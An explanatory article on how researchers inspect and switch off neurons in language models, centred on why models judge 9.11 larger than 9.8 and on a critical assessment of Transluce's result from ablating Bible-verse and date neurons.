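# Repairing single reasoning errors in language models by switching off neurons: the 9.11 and 9.8 case and others like it

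## What does it mean to switch off a neuron in a language model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a score for every word or word fragment that might come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use such models to produce their replies one word or fragment at a time. Much of the computation passes through small units called neurons. A modest-sized model has several hundred thousand of them. Each neuron produces a number, which anyone with a copy of the model can read and overwrite. A researcher can therefore switch a neuron off by fixing its number at zero, then run the model again to see whether the answer changes.

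Switching off neurons occasionally corrects a model's wrong answer. In the best-known case, which involves models that answer that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, researchers at Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, got one such model to answer correctly in 2024 by switching off neurons associated with Bible verses and dates. What we can conclude from such a result depends on what a neuron adds to an answer and how we know what it is "associated with".

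### From text to the next token

Text enters the model as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. The survey *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 9.11 often becomes three tokens, "9", "." and "11", but the split varies between models. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into a language model, reports that Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, groups digits in threes from the left, with any remaining one or two digits forming the last group. The "11" in 9.11 is therefore a single token. Early Llama models and the Qwen family use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), so 9.11 becomes four tokens.

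The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Layers add to this vector and never replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step for one layer as

$$h_{\text{new}} = h_{\text{old}} + \text{Attention}(h_{\text{old}}) + \text{FeedForward}(h')$$

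where $h'$ is the vector after the attention output has gone in. The running total at each token position is the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it.

Of the two added terms, the attention part comes from attention heads, which move information from one token position to another. Without them, no information about "9.8" could reach the position where the model produces its answer. The feed-forward part, also called the MLP, processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a fixed vector for each token in its vocabulary. The result is that token's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities.

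### What one neuron adds

Neurons are the units of the feed-forward layers. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of such a layer as a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\text{FeedForward}(x) = \sum_i a_i(x)\, v_i$$

Here $v_i$ is the neuron's output direction, a vector that is fixed after training. The activation $a_i(x)$ is a single number that the neuron computes from the residual stream $x$ at each token. In the simplest design, the neuron takes the dot product of $x$ with its own input vector $k_i$ and applies a simple nonlinear function $f$, so $a_i(x) = f(x \cdot k_i)$. Llama multiplies two such quantities, so its activations can be strongly negative or strongly positive.

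Because the layer only adds its neurons' contributions, we can calculate each neuron's direct effect on a token's score separately. If $e_w$ is the vocabulary vector of token $w$, neuron $i$ changes the score of $w$ by $a_i\,(e_w \cdot v_i)$, which makes the token more likely when it is positive and less likely when it is negative.

A toy model shows how small a change can reverse an answer. Suppose the model is asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is bigger, has written "9.", and must now write "8" or "11". Its residual stream holds only two numbers, the score of "8" and the score of "11". The stream enters the last feed-forward layer as (2.0, 1.5), so "8" is ahead. The layer has three neurons.

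| Neuron | Activation | Output direction | Adds to "8" | Adds to "11" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | (0.5, 0) | +1.0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | (0, 0.6) | 0 | +1.8 |
| C | −1 | (0.2, −0.2) | −0.2 | +0.2 |

The totals are 2.8 for "8" and 3.5 for "11", and softmax gives "11" a probability of 67%. Setting B's activation to zero lowers the score of "11" to 1.7 and leaves the score of "8" unchanged, so the probability of "8" rises to 75%. The arithmetic is the same whatever kind of text makes B fire, which might be dates, software versions or the digit 1.

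Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B, has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, or 458,752 in all. Switching off a neuron in an early layer changes the input to every later layer, which alters the activations of thousands of later neurons and the behaviour of later attention heads. These indirect effects may be larger than the neuron's direct effect on the scores.

### How neurons get their labels

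Many neurons respond to several unrelated things and are called polysemantic. One common explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because polysemantic neurons can also arise in networks that have enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

For this reason many researchers prefer to work with features, directions in the model's internal state that stand for a recognisable concept and that may cut across many neurons. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rewrite a vector $h$ of the model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Training minimises

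$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rewritten vector and $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active. The first term penalises inaccurate copies and the second penalises the use of many features at once. The copy is never perfect, and some of the features that come out play no part in what the model does.

Using neurons requires no second network, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 458,752 of them, too many to study by hand. Choi, Huang and colleagues at Transluce automated the job in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (2024). They ran the model on a large collection of chatbot conversations and web text, and recorded the excerpts on which each neuron's activation was highest and, separately, most negative. Another language model, the explainer, received 10 to 20 of these excerpts with the strongest tokens marked and wrote a short description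 of what they had in common. It did this 25 times for each neuron and sign. A third model, the simulator, used each description alone to predict the neuron's activations on new excerpts. The description whose predictions correlated best with the real activations became the neuron's label. The database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron.

On 100 randomly chosen neurons, these labels had an average correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.55 for labels by a human expert who could revise them using the same simulator. The scores themselves are less reliable than the ranking, since they fell to 0.38 and 0.34 with a different simulator that had not been trained on descriptions of this kind.

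A more basic problem is that the score can miss a description that is too broad, because Choi and colleagues tested each one on 20 excerpts where the neuron fired most strongly and only 5 random ones. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how this can happen with a similar mix. If a neuron fires only on "2000" and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001", half the description is wrong, but a handful of random excerpts will almost never contain "2001", so the mistake will almost never lower the score. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, measured how often this happens by making correct descriptions twice as broad, using random inputs, and checking whether the score fell. It fell for more than 99% of neurons when the test inputs were a fair sample, but for only 60% when half of them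 were excerpts where the neuron fired most strongly. A description can also be too narrow, as when it names just one of the things a polysemantic neuron responds to.

Huang and colleagues also tested earlier labels, which GPT-4 had written for neurons in the older model GPT-2 XL. They picked 300 neurons whose labels had some of the highest scores. The neurons activated on 64% of the phrases that fitted their labels, and 50% of the phrases that activated them fitted the labels. They also altered the activations and found no evidence that the neurons carried the labelled concept into the model's output. The Llama labels come from a better procedure, so these figures do not apply directly to them, but their scoring has the same weakness.

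Choi and colleagues report two further gaps in their labels. The labels describe only the text that activates a neuron most strongly, but the neurons that matter most for a given output are sometimes only moderately active, on text the labels don't cover. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on passages with nothing biblical in them. A label such as "Bible verses" is therefore weak evidence of what a neuron does in a question about decimals, even if it fairly summarizes the text that activates the neuron most strongly.

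### Finding out what causes an answer

The simplest way to test whether a unit inside a model causes an error is ablation, which replaces the unit's activation with zero or with its average over many texts. If the wrong answer disappears, the unit was necessary for the error on that input, given everything else the model was doing. It may not have been sufficient. Barez and colleagues call components sufficient only if they still produce the behaviour when the activations of all the others come from a different run. Concluding that a unit played no part because the answer survived ablation is even less safe, because models often have several ways to produce the same output. A careful experimenter also switches off an equal number of randomly chosen units, to check whether any disturbance of that size would have changed the answer.

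The choice between zero and the average can decide the result. In the toy model, suppose neuron B has an average activation of 2.5 on ordinary text. Replacing its 3 with 2.5 lowers the score of "11" only to 3.2, which is still above 2.8, so the error stays. Zeroing worked because it removed the activation that B has on nearly all text, most of which had little to do with this question. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, add that zeroing may push a model into internal states it never reaches on its own.

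Activation patching avoids that extreme by using values from a real run. The experimenter gives the model two inputs, copies the activation of some unit from the first run into the second, and checks whether the second answer changes. Huang and colleagues give the example prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a neuron carries the year, giving it the value it had for another year should make the model name the year after that one. This is stronger evidence than ablation provides, because the answer has to change in a predicted direction. The result holds for the pair of inputs the experimenter chose, and another pair may point to other units.

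Running such a test separately for each of 458,752 neurons would be slow, so experimenters use attribution to estimate all the effects at once. They pick an output to explain, usually the score of one answer minus that of another, and compute its gradient for each neuron, which is the rate at which the output changes as the neuron's activation changes. Multiplying the activation by the gradient gives the neuron's estimated contribution. For "11" minus "8" in the toy model, the contributions are −1.0 for A, +1.8 for B and +0.4 for C. Adding these to the gap of −0.5 already in the stream gives exactly the final lead of 0.7. In a real network, later layers make the relation nonlinear, and the estimate can be badly off for a neuron whose removal causes changes in those layers. Experimenters therefore use attribution to choose candidates, which they then have to confirm by ablation or patching.

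Steering pushes the model's state in a chosen direction, either by adding a vector to the residual stream or by holding particular neurons at a chosen value. Geva and colleagues, for example, cut the toxicity of GPT-2's output by almost half by raising the weight of 10 neurons. But steering can correct an error without showing where it came from. In the toy model, raising neuron A from 2 to 4 brings "8" to 3.8 and corrects the answer, even though A already favored the correct answer.

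Two other tools read the model's state without changing it. A probe is a simple classifier or regression trained to recover some piece of information from the activations, such as which of two numbers is larger. If it succeeds, the activations contain that information in recoverable form. However, a powerful enough probe may compute the answer itself, so researchers keep probes simple and check how well the same probe can learn random labels. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream at an earlier layer, as though the model ended there. Repeating this at each layer shows how the model's provisional answer changes. Early layers may hold information in a form that the final step cannot decode, so an unclear result there does not mean the information is absent. Neither tool can show by itself that the information it finds influences the model's answer.

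### Switching off and removing

In most of these experiments, the change lasts only for a single run. *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025), which examines the decimal error in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, uses a Python library called nnsight to alter activations while the model processes the prompt. The weights, which are the numbers learned in training and stored in the model's file, stay the same, so the model gives its old answer again when it is run without the alteration. The experimenter can also limit the change to one question, or to a few token positions within it.

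A permanent repair changes the model's weights. For a single neuron, this only requires replacing its output direction $v_i$ with zeros, so that the neuron adds nothing on any text. On the question that prompted the repair, the result is identical to zeroing the neuron's activation at every position during the run. But the change also removes the neuron's contribution on all other text, including where it was helping the model reach a correct answer.

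## Why do language models say that 9.11 is larger than 9.8?

The number 9.8 is larger than 9.11 because 9.8 equals 9.80, and 80 hundredths are more than 11 hundredths. Treating the digits after the decimal point as whole numbers gives the wrong answer, 9.11, because 11 is more than 8.

This faulty rule is often right. It works whenever both numbers have the same number of decimal places, and for some other pairs, such as 9.85 and 9.8. If one number has a single digit after the point, from 1 to 9, and the other has two, from 10 to 99, the rule always picks the longer number, but the shorter one is larger in 360 of the 810 possible pairs. A model that followed the rule could still do well on a test of decimal comparison, depending on the pairs in the test.

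### How the error became known

In July 2024 Sun Nan beat Chanté Moore on the Chinese television show *Singer 2024*, 13.8% of the online vote to 13.11%. Some viewers joked that Moore had the larger number, and one suggested asking AI. According to The Star's *Maths test stumps AI models* (2024), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, the chatbots Kimi and Baixiaoying first gave the wrong answer, then gave the right one after a user led them through the problem step by step. Alibaba's Qwen ran a short Python program instead.

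The question spread further after researchers Bill Yuchen Lin of the Allen Institute and Riley Goodside of Scale AI posted about it on X. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a model from Mistral all answered 9.11 when asked whether 9.9 or 9.11 was bigger.

Reports from that week disagree about Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot. The Star reported that it answered correctly and explained that US$9.90 is clearly more money than US$9.11. TechNode's *Large language models are rubbish at elementary level math* (2024) lists it among the models that failed. Both reports may be accurate, because chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a small change in wording can shift those probabilities.

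### Dates, verses and software versions

In some contexts, 9.11 comes after 9.8. September 11 is later than September 8, Matthew 9:11 follows Matthew 9:8, and version 9.11 of a program is normally newer than version 9.8. Liang (2025), in *9.9 vs 9.11*, argues that the question is ambiguous without context, so a model that uses a different context from the one the user intended will appear to be bad at maths. Transluce's explanation, in which neurons for Bible verses and dates interfere with the comparison, is a version of this idea.

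If this explanation is correct, stating the context should correct the answer. TechNode reports that ChatGPT and Kimi switched to the right answer once users added "in terms of numerical value". This is weak evidence because the users added those words after seeing a wrong answer. With only two numbers to choose from, a model that switched its answer whenever it was challenged would also have been right the second time. Including the same words in the first question would be a better test.

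Models can also make the opposite mistake and read version numbers as decimals. In July 2025 Liang asked several models which *version* is bigger, 9.9 or 9.11. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 9.9 and justified it with decimal arithmetic. Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 9.11, but its explanation mixed up versions and decimals. The test was small and appeared on the blog of a company that sells software for testing models. Still, it shows that a model can treat the numbers as decimals even when asked about versions. It doesn't show whether verses or dates contributed to the errors of 2024.

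### Comparing the token "11" with the token "8"

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* attributes the error to tokenization. The survey argues that when "11" is a single token, the model compares it with "8", the last token of 9.8, and picks 11 as larger. The model must have learned from text that 11 is more than 8 and then used that fact where it doesn't apply, since the tokens' index numbers in the vocabulary carry no information about size.

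If this explanation is right, a model that reads one digit at a time should be less prone to the error, because the first digits after the point, 1 and 8, are enough to show that 9.8 is larger. But the Qwen models read numbers this way, and at least one of them still makes the error, as shown below, so a single "11" token is not necessary for it. Such a token may still make the error more likely in models that have one, such as Llama 3.1.

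The survey offers some indirect support. In its tests of 2026 models, Claude Opus 4.6 could compare much longer decimals than GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 while staying at least 90% accurate. The survey attributes this gap to differences in tokenization. But the models also differ in size and training data, so to isolate the effect of tokenization, someone would have to train the same model twice with different tokenizers.

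### Does the model store digits or sizes?

Tokenization only determines what enters the model. The model might then represent a number as a size, like a position along a line, or as separate digits. Levy and Geva (2024) argue in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10* that models use separate digits. They started from the kinds of mistakes that models make.

Levy and Geva gave Llama 3 8B 5,000 addition problems with seven numbers each. Most of its wrong answers were off by exact multiples of 10 or 100, whereas a model working with slightly imprecise sizes should have made errors close to the right answer. For a sum of 833, an answer such as 633 or 823 was more likely than 831 or 834. They then asked the model to compare whole numbers below 1,000 that differ in a single digit, such as 121 and 171. It was right 94% of the time when the units digit differed, 97%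 for the tens and 92% for the hundreds. A model that compared sizes should have done best on the hundreds, because those numbers are at least 100 apart, while numbers that differ in the units digit are at most 9 apart.

Next they trained probes to read the digits from the residual stream. Each probe has two outputs, which place a digit $t$ on a circle like the hours on a ten-hour clock:

$$\text{circle}(t) = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{10},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{10}\right)$$

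A set of probes, one for each base-10 digit, recovered every digit of a held-out number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B. The rate stayed below about 20% in most other bases, and a single probe for the whole number succeeded less than 1% of the time.

To check whether the model uses this information, Levy and Geva gave Llama prompts such as "375+0=" and, at layer 3, moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 and drops any carry. Doing this to the tens digit should turn 375 into 325. The model gave the exact intended number 10% to 15% of the time, depending on the digit, and came close about half the time. Random replacement would succeed in 0.1% of cases, so the digit codes influence the answer. But the low success rate means the model may well use other representations too, as the researchers acknowledge.

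How this would produce the decimal error is less clear. A model that stored 9.11 as nine units, one tenth and one hundredth could compare the digits from left to right and get the right answer. To go wrong, it would have to put the digits in the wrong places, for example by storing "11" as one ten and one unit and "8" as eight units. Levy and Geva studied only whole numbers and left fractions for later work, so their experiments don't show whether this happens.

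There is also good evidence that models represent the size of numbers. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, trained simpler probes to read the logarithm of a number from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. The readings correlated strongly with the true values, but at every layer fewer than half were within 1%. Pushing Mistral's residual stream towards "larger" increased its answers to addition problems up to 73% of the time.

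*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (Cacioli, 2026) tried to resolve this question with methods from the study of human perception. Weber's law states that the smallest difference people can notice between two quantities is proportional to their size. This fits a logarithmic scale, on which 10 and 20 are as far apart as 100 and 200. Cacioli measured the distances between the internal states for 26 whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. In both models, a logarithmic scale fitted better than an evenly spaced one at all 16 later layers. Logarithmic size explained 55% to 63% of the variation in the distances, and the number of digits explained 8% to 15%.

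Cacioli concludes that digit structure is real but less important than size. This conclusion is not enough to refute Levy and Geva.

The number of digits is different from the digits themselves. For example, 121 and 171 both have three digits. Only two of Cacioli's 26 numbers, 15 and 150, have more than one nonzero digit, so the test could hardly have detected separate codes for tens and units. A model may well hold information about both the number of digits and the digits themselves.

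Having a scale of sizes doesn't guarantee correct answers either. On questions such as whether three dozen is more than twenty-eight, Llama answered reliably only when the numbers differed by about 20% or more, and Mistral showed no such pattern. Both models performed at chance when they compared durations or distances, even though their internal scales for these were logarithmic too. Cacioli found that shifting the internal state along the size direction affected answers mainly when done in early layers, where the scale was weakest.

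The number 9.8 is only 7.6% larger than 9.11. If Llama's 20% threshold also applied to decimals, the model could not tell the two apart by size alone, and its answer would have to depend on some other cue. Close numbers are also harder for stronger models. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was right over 92% of the time when comparing numbers in different notations, and that errors were especially common when the two numbers were close.

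The proposed causes lead to different mistakes once we vary the numbers:

| Pair, larger number first | Read as dates, verses or versions | Digits after the point compared as whole numbers | Imprecise sense of size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.8 and 9.11 | wrong | wrong | sometimes wrong |
| 9.8 and 9.74 | wrong less often | wrong | often wrong |
| 9.80 and 9.11 | right | right | sometimes wrong |
| 9.82 and 9.81 | right | right | often wrong |

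The first two causes lead to different answers only for 9.74, because no month has 74 days and few chapters of the Bible have 74 verses. For other numbers they lead to the same answers, because putting verses or versions in order means comparing the parts after the point as whole numbers. We can therefore rarely tell from the answers alone which of the two causes is responsible.

### When the model explains its wrong answer

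*Tool-Augmented Policy Optimization* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a paper on training models to use search engines and run code, includes an answer from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to the question of whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger. The model reasons in writing before it answers. It first writes, correctly, that both numbers are decimals with the whole part 9. It then compares the decimal parts, writes that ".11 is greater than .8" because 11 is greater than 8, and concludes that 9.11 is larger.

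This is some evidence against the idea that a distracting concept causes the error. The text mentions no dates, verses or versions, and it describes the numbers as decimals from the start. If the model had treated the question as one about versions, we would expect the word "decimal" to make it switch to the right method. It seems more likely that the model applied a bad rule for decimals.

A weaker form of the distraction account could still be true. A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of its internal computation, so neurons that respond to verses or versions might still have raised the probability of the faulty sentence as the model wrote it. But those neurons would then be supplying a rule for ordering numbers, and it would be misleading to call them a distraction. Switching off such neurons in Qwen just before it compares .11 with .8 could test this. Wu and colleagues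 had no reason to try it because they were trying to teach the model to use tools, and their trained version ran a line of Python and answered 9.8.

Reasoning helps when it includes the right step. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) prints an answer from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a much smaller model trained to reason at length. Asked whether 8.11 or 8.9 is larger, the model rewrites 0.9 as 0.90, compares that with 0.11 and correctly chooses 8.9. These are single examples, so they don't show how often either model gets such questions right.

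### Which models still make the error?

The leading chat models in Liang's July 2025 test all answered the original question correctly, that 9.9 is bigger than 9.11, including GPT-4o, which had been wrong a year earlier. But the question was famous by then, and a model may have learned the answer without learning to compare decimals. Less familiar questions are better evidence of that ability.

GPT-5, which came out later that year, did poorly on one of them when it answered without extended reasoning. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum, *Gpt-5-chat-latest, can't solve*, a user reported that the chat version solved 5.9 = x + 5.11 about 45% of the time when the prompt was on one line, but only about 10% of the time when the same text was split over three. The thread also includes a correct solution, x = 0.79, which the model gave after being told to write both numbers with the same number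 of decimal places. United Nations University's *GPT-5 and the High School Math Problem* describes a similar failure in Microsoft 365, where GPT-5 solved 10.9 = x + 10.11 and got −0.21 instead of 0.79. We would expect a negative result if the model had taken 10.11 to be the larger number, although subtraction can go wrong in other ways.

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* has the most detailed results for 2026 models. It tested GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 on 44 combinations of task and number format. With minimal reasoning, Gemini 3 scored 92.5% on numbers of ordinary length and 63.4% on longer ones. With extensive reasoning, it scored 86.4% and 85.0%, and used 21 times as many tokens. On the longer numbers, reasoning added about 29 percentage points on arithmetic and digit manipulation, but only 9 on the group of tasks that includes comparison.

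The survey says that state-of-the-art models still make the 9.11 error, but it reports no result on that question for any of the three models. Its figures show that these models had trouble with long numbers, which is a different weakness. These tests include no case of a 2026 model saying that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, and the companies have since released newer models.

Older open models such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct have the same weights as when they were released, so anyone can still reproduce the error in them, at least with some prompt formats. Experiments on neurons also require open models, because outside researchers can't read or overwrite the activations of commercial chatbots.

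## What happened when neurons for Bible verses and dates were switched off?

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got 55% of a set of decimal comparisons right, and 76% after researchers switched off the 500 neurons whose labels best matched the phrase "bible verses". Meng, Huang and colleagues at Transluce reported this in October 2024 in *Monitor*, a demonstration of their program for inspecting and altering a language model's internals. Switching off random neurons had no such effect, so the choice of neurons clearly mattered. It is much less clear that the neurons' association with the Bible explains the higher score, or that the model became better at comparing decimals.

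### From a label to a switched-off neuron

Monitor uses labels that Choi and colleagues produced for every neuron in the model, one for positive activations and one for negative. One neuron, for example, has its highest values on text about the East Coast and the eastern Sierra, and its lowest on text about the Pacific Northwest. Setting a neuron to zero removes both kinds of contribution, even if only one label matched what the researcher was looking for.

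After the model answers a user's question, Monitor ranks the model's neurons by their activation on the question or by their attribution to a chosen token of the answer. There are too many top-ranked neurons to read their labels one by one, so a component called the AI linter groups neurons with related labels into clusters. Choi and colleagues say the linter sometimes fails to find informative clusters. The user can switch off a cluster and ask the question again.

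The user can also choose neurons by concept. Monitor finds the neurons whose labels most closely match a phrase such as "bible verses", and the user sets those neurons to zero. The search doesn't take the question into account, so it can return neurons that barely activate when the model reads about decimals. It can also miss neurons that affect the answer but have misleading labels.

### One question

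When Meng and colleagues asked Llama whether 9.8 or 9.11 was bigger, it chose 9.11. The clusters of neurons that Monitor found included one for Bible verses and one for terrorist attacks, the second presumably because Americans call the attacks of September 11, 2001 "9/11". After the researchers switched off these clusters, the model chose 9.8. They suggested that the model had partly been reading the numbers as verses or dates.

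This shows that the neurons were necessary for the wrong answer to that question, but little more, because someone who can try several clusters from a list has a good chance of finding one that flips the answer, especially if the model was nearly undecided. However, *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* reports that switching off eight neurons chosen by another method failed to correct the same answer.

### 1,280 questions

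Meng and colleagues also ran a larger test, in which they chose the neurons by searching for a concept. They took 20 whole numbers and gave each one of four one-digit endings and one of four two-digit endings, which produces pairs such as 9.8 and 9.11. Each pair went into two question templates, in both orders:

$$20 \times 4 \times 4 \times 2 \times 2 = 1{,}280$$

| Neurons switched off | Correct answers |
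|---|---|
| None | 55% |
| Randomly chosen neurons | 54% to 57% |
| The 500 best matches for "bible verses" | 76% |
| A combined set that also covers dates | 79% (in the table) or 77% (in the text) |

The 500 neurons make up about 0.1% of the model's 458,752. Switching them off produced about 269 more correct answers, far more than switching off random neurons did. But the questions contain only 16 different pairs of endings, each repeated 80 times. Correcting every question for three or four pairs, and none for the rest, would account for nearly all of the gain. Separate results for each pair would show whether this happened.

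The evidence that the date neurons contribute to the error is weaker than the evidence for the verse neurons. Switching off the date neurons as well as the verse neurons raised accuracy by 3 percentage points according to the table, or 1 point according to the text, and the results for random neurons varied by 3 points. The terrorist-attack neurons could have made little difference in this test, because 9.11 appears in at most 16 of the 1,280 questions and a number such as 14.11 has no obvious link to the attacks. The larger test is therefore mostly evidence about the neurons labelled as Bible verses.

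Llama answered 55% of the questions correctly before any neurons were switched off, which is odd if Bible verses explain its errors. A model that always ordered these numbers as verses would get every question wrong, because the number with two digits after the point is always the later verse. If Llama treated the numbers as verses, it did so only on some questions, or the effect was usually too weak to decide the answer.

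A model could score near 50% for other reasons. If it always chose the number mentioned first, it would get exactly half of the questions right, because each pair appears in both orders. It could also score near 50% by handling one template well and the other badly. These causes need different repairs, and the overall percentage doesn't show which one is responsible.

Even on the most favourable reading, the neurons account for only part of the problem. The unmodified model gave about 576 wrong answers, and switching off the neurons reduced that to about 307, just over half as many.

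Meng and colleagues warn that their result may be overfitted. The search phrase and the number of neurons had to be chosen, and choosing them by the score on a set of questions would make the final score on those questions too high. The remedy is to choose the neurons using some of the questions and report accuracy on the others, preferably with whole numbers and endings that weren't used in the choice.

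### Did the neurons make the model think of the Bible?

Meng and colleagues offer two other explanations for the improvement, neither of which requires the model to have confused decimals with verses. The neurons may have been a general distraction, in which case their connection with verses was irrelevant. Or they may have been polysemantic, so that something other than the Bible made them fire on decimals and affect the answer.

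Someone could test the idea of a general distraction by switching off neurons for other irrelevant concepts, such as cooking or football. If accuracy rose just as much, the Bible would have no special role. Switching off random neurons, as in the original test, doesn't settle this, because most neurons contribute little to any one answer. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a newer and larger model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each input raised the model's prediction loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%.

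If Llama is at all similar, switching off 500 random neurons should barely affect it. A fairer comparison would use 500 neurons that are as active on the decimal questions as the Bible-verse neurons but have unrelated labels.

The polysemantic explanation is harder to test because it depends on what these neurons add to the model's state when they fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that one neuron in the same Llama model adds the name "John" both in a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The label from Choi and colleagues describes when the neuron activates and doesn't include the name.

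A neuron with a biblical label could affect decimals in a similar way, by adding something like "11 comes after 8" without adding anything about the Bible. That idea is useful for ordering verses but harmful for comparing decimals. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. This makes it less likely that the neurons were responding to the decimal and also adding an unrelated biblical idea. But the figure covers neurons in general, and nobody has reported it for the 500 that Meng and colleagues switched off.

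Tigges and colleagues give another reason to measure how strongly those 500 neurons fired. Most neurons in their model had a single or clearly dominant role, though some were polysemantic. A neuron had most of its influence when its activation was in the top or bottom 3% of its range. Labels like those of Choi and colleagues describe roughly this extreme range. If the Bible-verse neurons fired that strongly on decimals, their labels leave out an important part of what they do. If they fired weakly, the gain must have come from many small contributions or from a few exceptional neurons.

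The search returns 500 neurons even if fewer than that respond to Bible verses. Further down the list, the labels may be about religion in general, or about other numbered references such as sections of a law. Choi and colleagues say they learned from early use of Monitor that precise labels matter, because altering a model works better when we also know which related text does not activate a neuron. One could measure the gain from switching off the best 50 matches, then the best 100, and so on. If most of the gain came from neurons far down the list, "bible verses" would be a poor description of what was removed.

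*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should test every finding of this kind against explicit alternatives. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it checked many places without correcting for the number of checks. Méloux and colleagues say that several methods for explaining neural networks, including some that intervene on the network, can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights.

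The decimal result is stronger evidence than the dead salmon scan, because switching off the chosen neurons changed the answers by a large amount and switching off random neurons didn't. But a search through hundreds of thousands of labels will often turn up a concept related to the numbers in a question, and September 11 and Matthew 9:11 are easy to connect with 9.11 after the fact. Choi and colleagues write that users of Monitor have pinpointed previously unknown spurious correlations behind known failures, which goes beyond the evidence in the case of decimals.

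### The shorter number was always the right answer

In all 1,280 questions, the number with one digit after the point is larger than the number with two. A model could therefore get a perfect score by always choosing the number with fewer digits, without comparing the numbers.

This selection is unusual because the shorter number is larger in only 360 of the 810 possible pairs of a one-digit and a two-digit ending. The longer number is larger in 441. The other nine pairs, such as 9.1 and 9.10, are equal, so 801 pairs have a right answer.

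| How the model chooses | Score on the 1,280 questions | Score on the 801 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the true values | 100% | 100% |
| Picks the number with fewer digits | 100% | 45% |
| Compares the endings as whole numbers, as for verses | 0% | 55% |
| Picks the number mentioned first, with both orders tested | 50% | 50% |

Meng and colleagues had good reason to choose such pairs, since these are the ones where the error occurs. But if the same kind of answer is right for every question in a test, the test can't show whether switching off the neurons repaired the error or biased the model towards that kind of answer.

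Switching off these neurons could create such a bias. Neurons that respond to verse references may well respond to any two-digit number after a punctuation mark. If some of them raise the score of the longer number whenever this pattern appears, switching them off will favour the shorter number on every question, regardless of which number is larger. Switching off neuron B in the toy model had this effect.

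The bias wouldn't have to be large. Suppose that the model's preference for the shorter number varies from question to question along a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the model chooses the shorter number whenever this preference is above zero. Its accuracy on the 1,280 questions is then

$$\text{accuracy} = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $x$. An accuracy of 55% means that $\mu/\sigma$ is about 0.13, and 76% means that it is about 0.71. Adding the same 0.58 standard deviations to every question would produce the entire improvement, even though the addition contains no information about which number is larger.

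The same shift would lower accuracy on pairs where the longer number is larger. For illustration, if the untouched model got 90% of those questions right and its preferences had the same spread, the shift would reduce its accuracy on them to about 76%. Accuracy over all 801 pairs would rise from about 74% to 76%, a gain of about 2 points, compared with 21 on the original test.

This calculation shows that a simple bias could explain the published accuracies, but the repaired model may instead have become better at comparing decimals. The original test can't distinguish between the two explanations.

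Language models do rely on such shortcuts in a related task. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, gave seven models from the Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families questions such as whether 110 cm or 1.2 m is larger. These questions contain two simple cues, which numeral is larger and which unit is larger. In this example the cues point to different answers, since 110 is more than 1.2 but a metre is more than a centimetre. The models did well when both cues favoured the same answer, and made most of their mistakes when the cues favoured different answers with nearly equal strength.

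Sasaki and colleagues then tried to predict how strongly a model would prefer one answer when comparing metric lengths that differed by a factor of less than about 1.6, the hardest cases. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the true difference between the lengths explained only 2% of the variation in the model's preferences, while the two simple cues explained 76%. Shifting the model's internal state along directions that matched the cues also shifted its answers. Without questions where the cues conflict, the model could easily have seemed to be converting units and comparing lengths.

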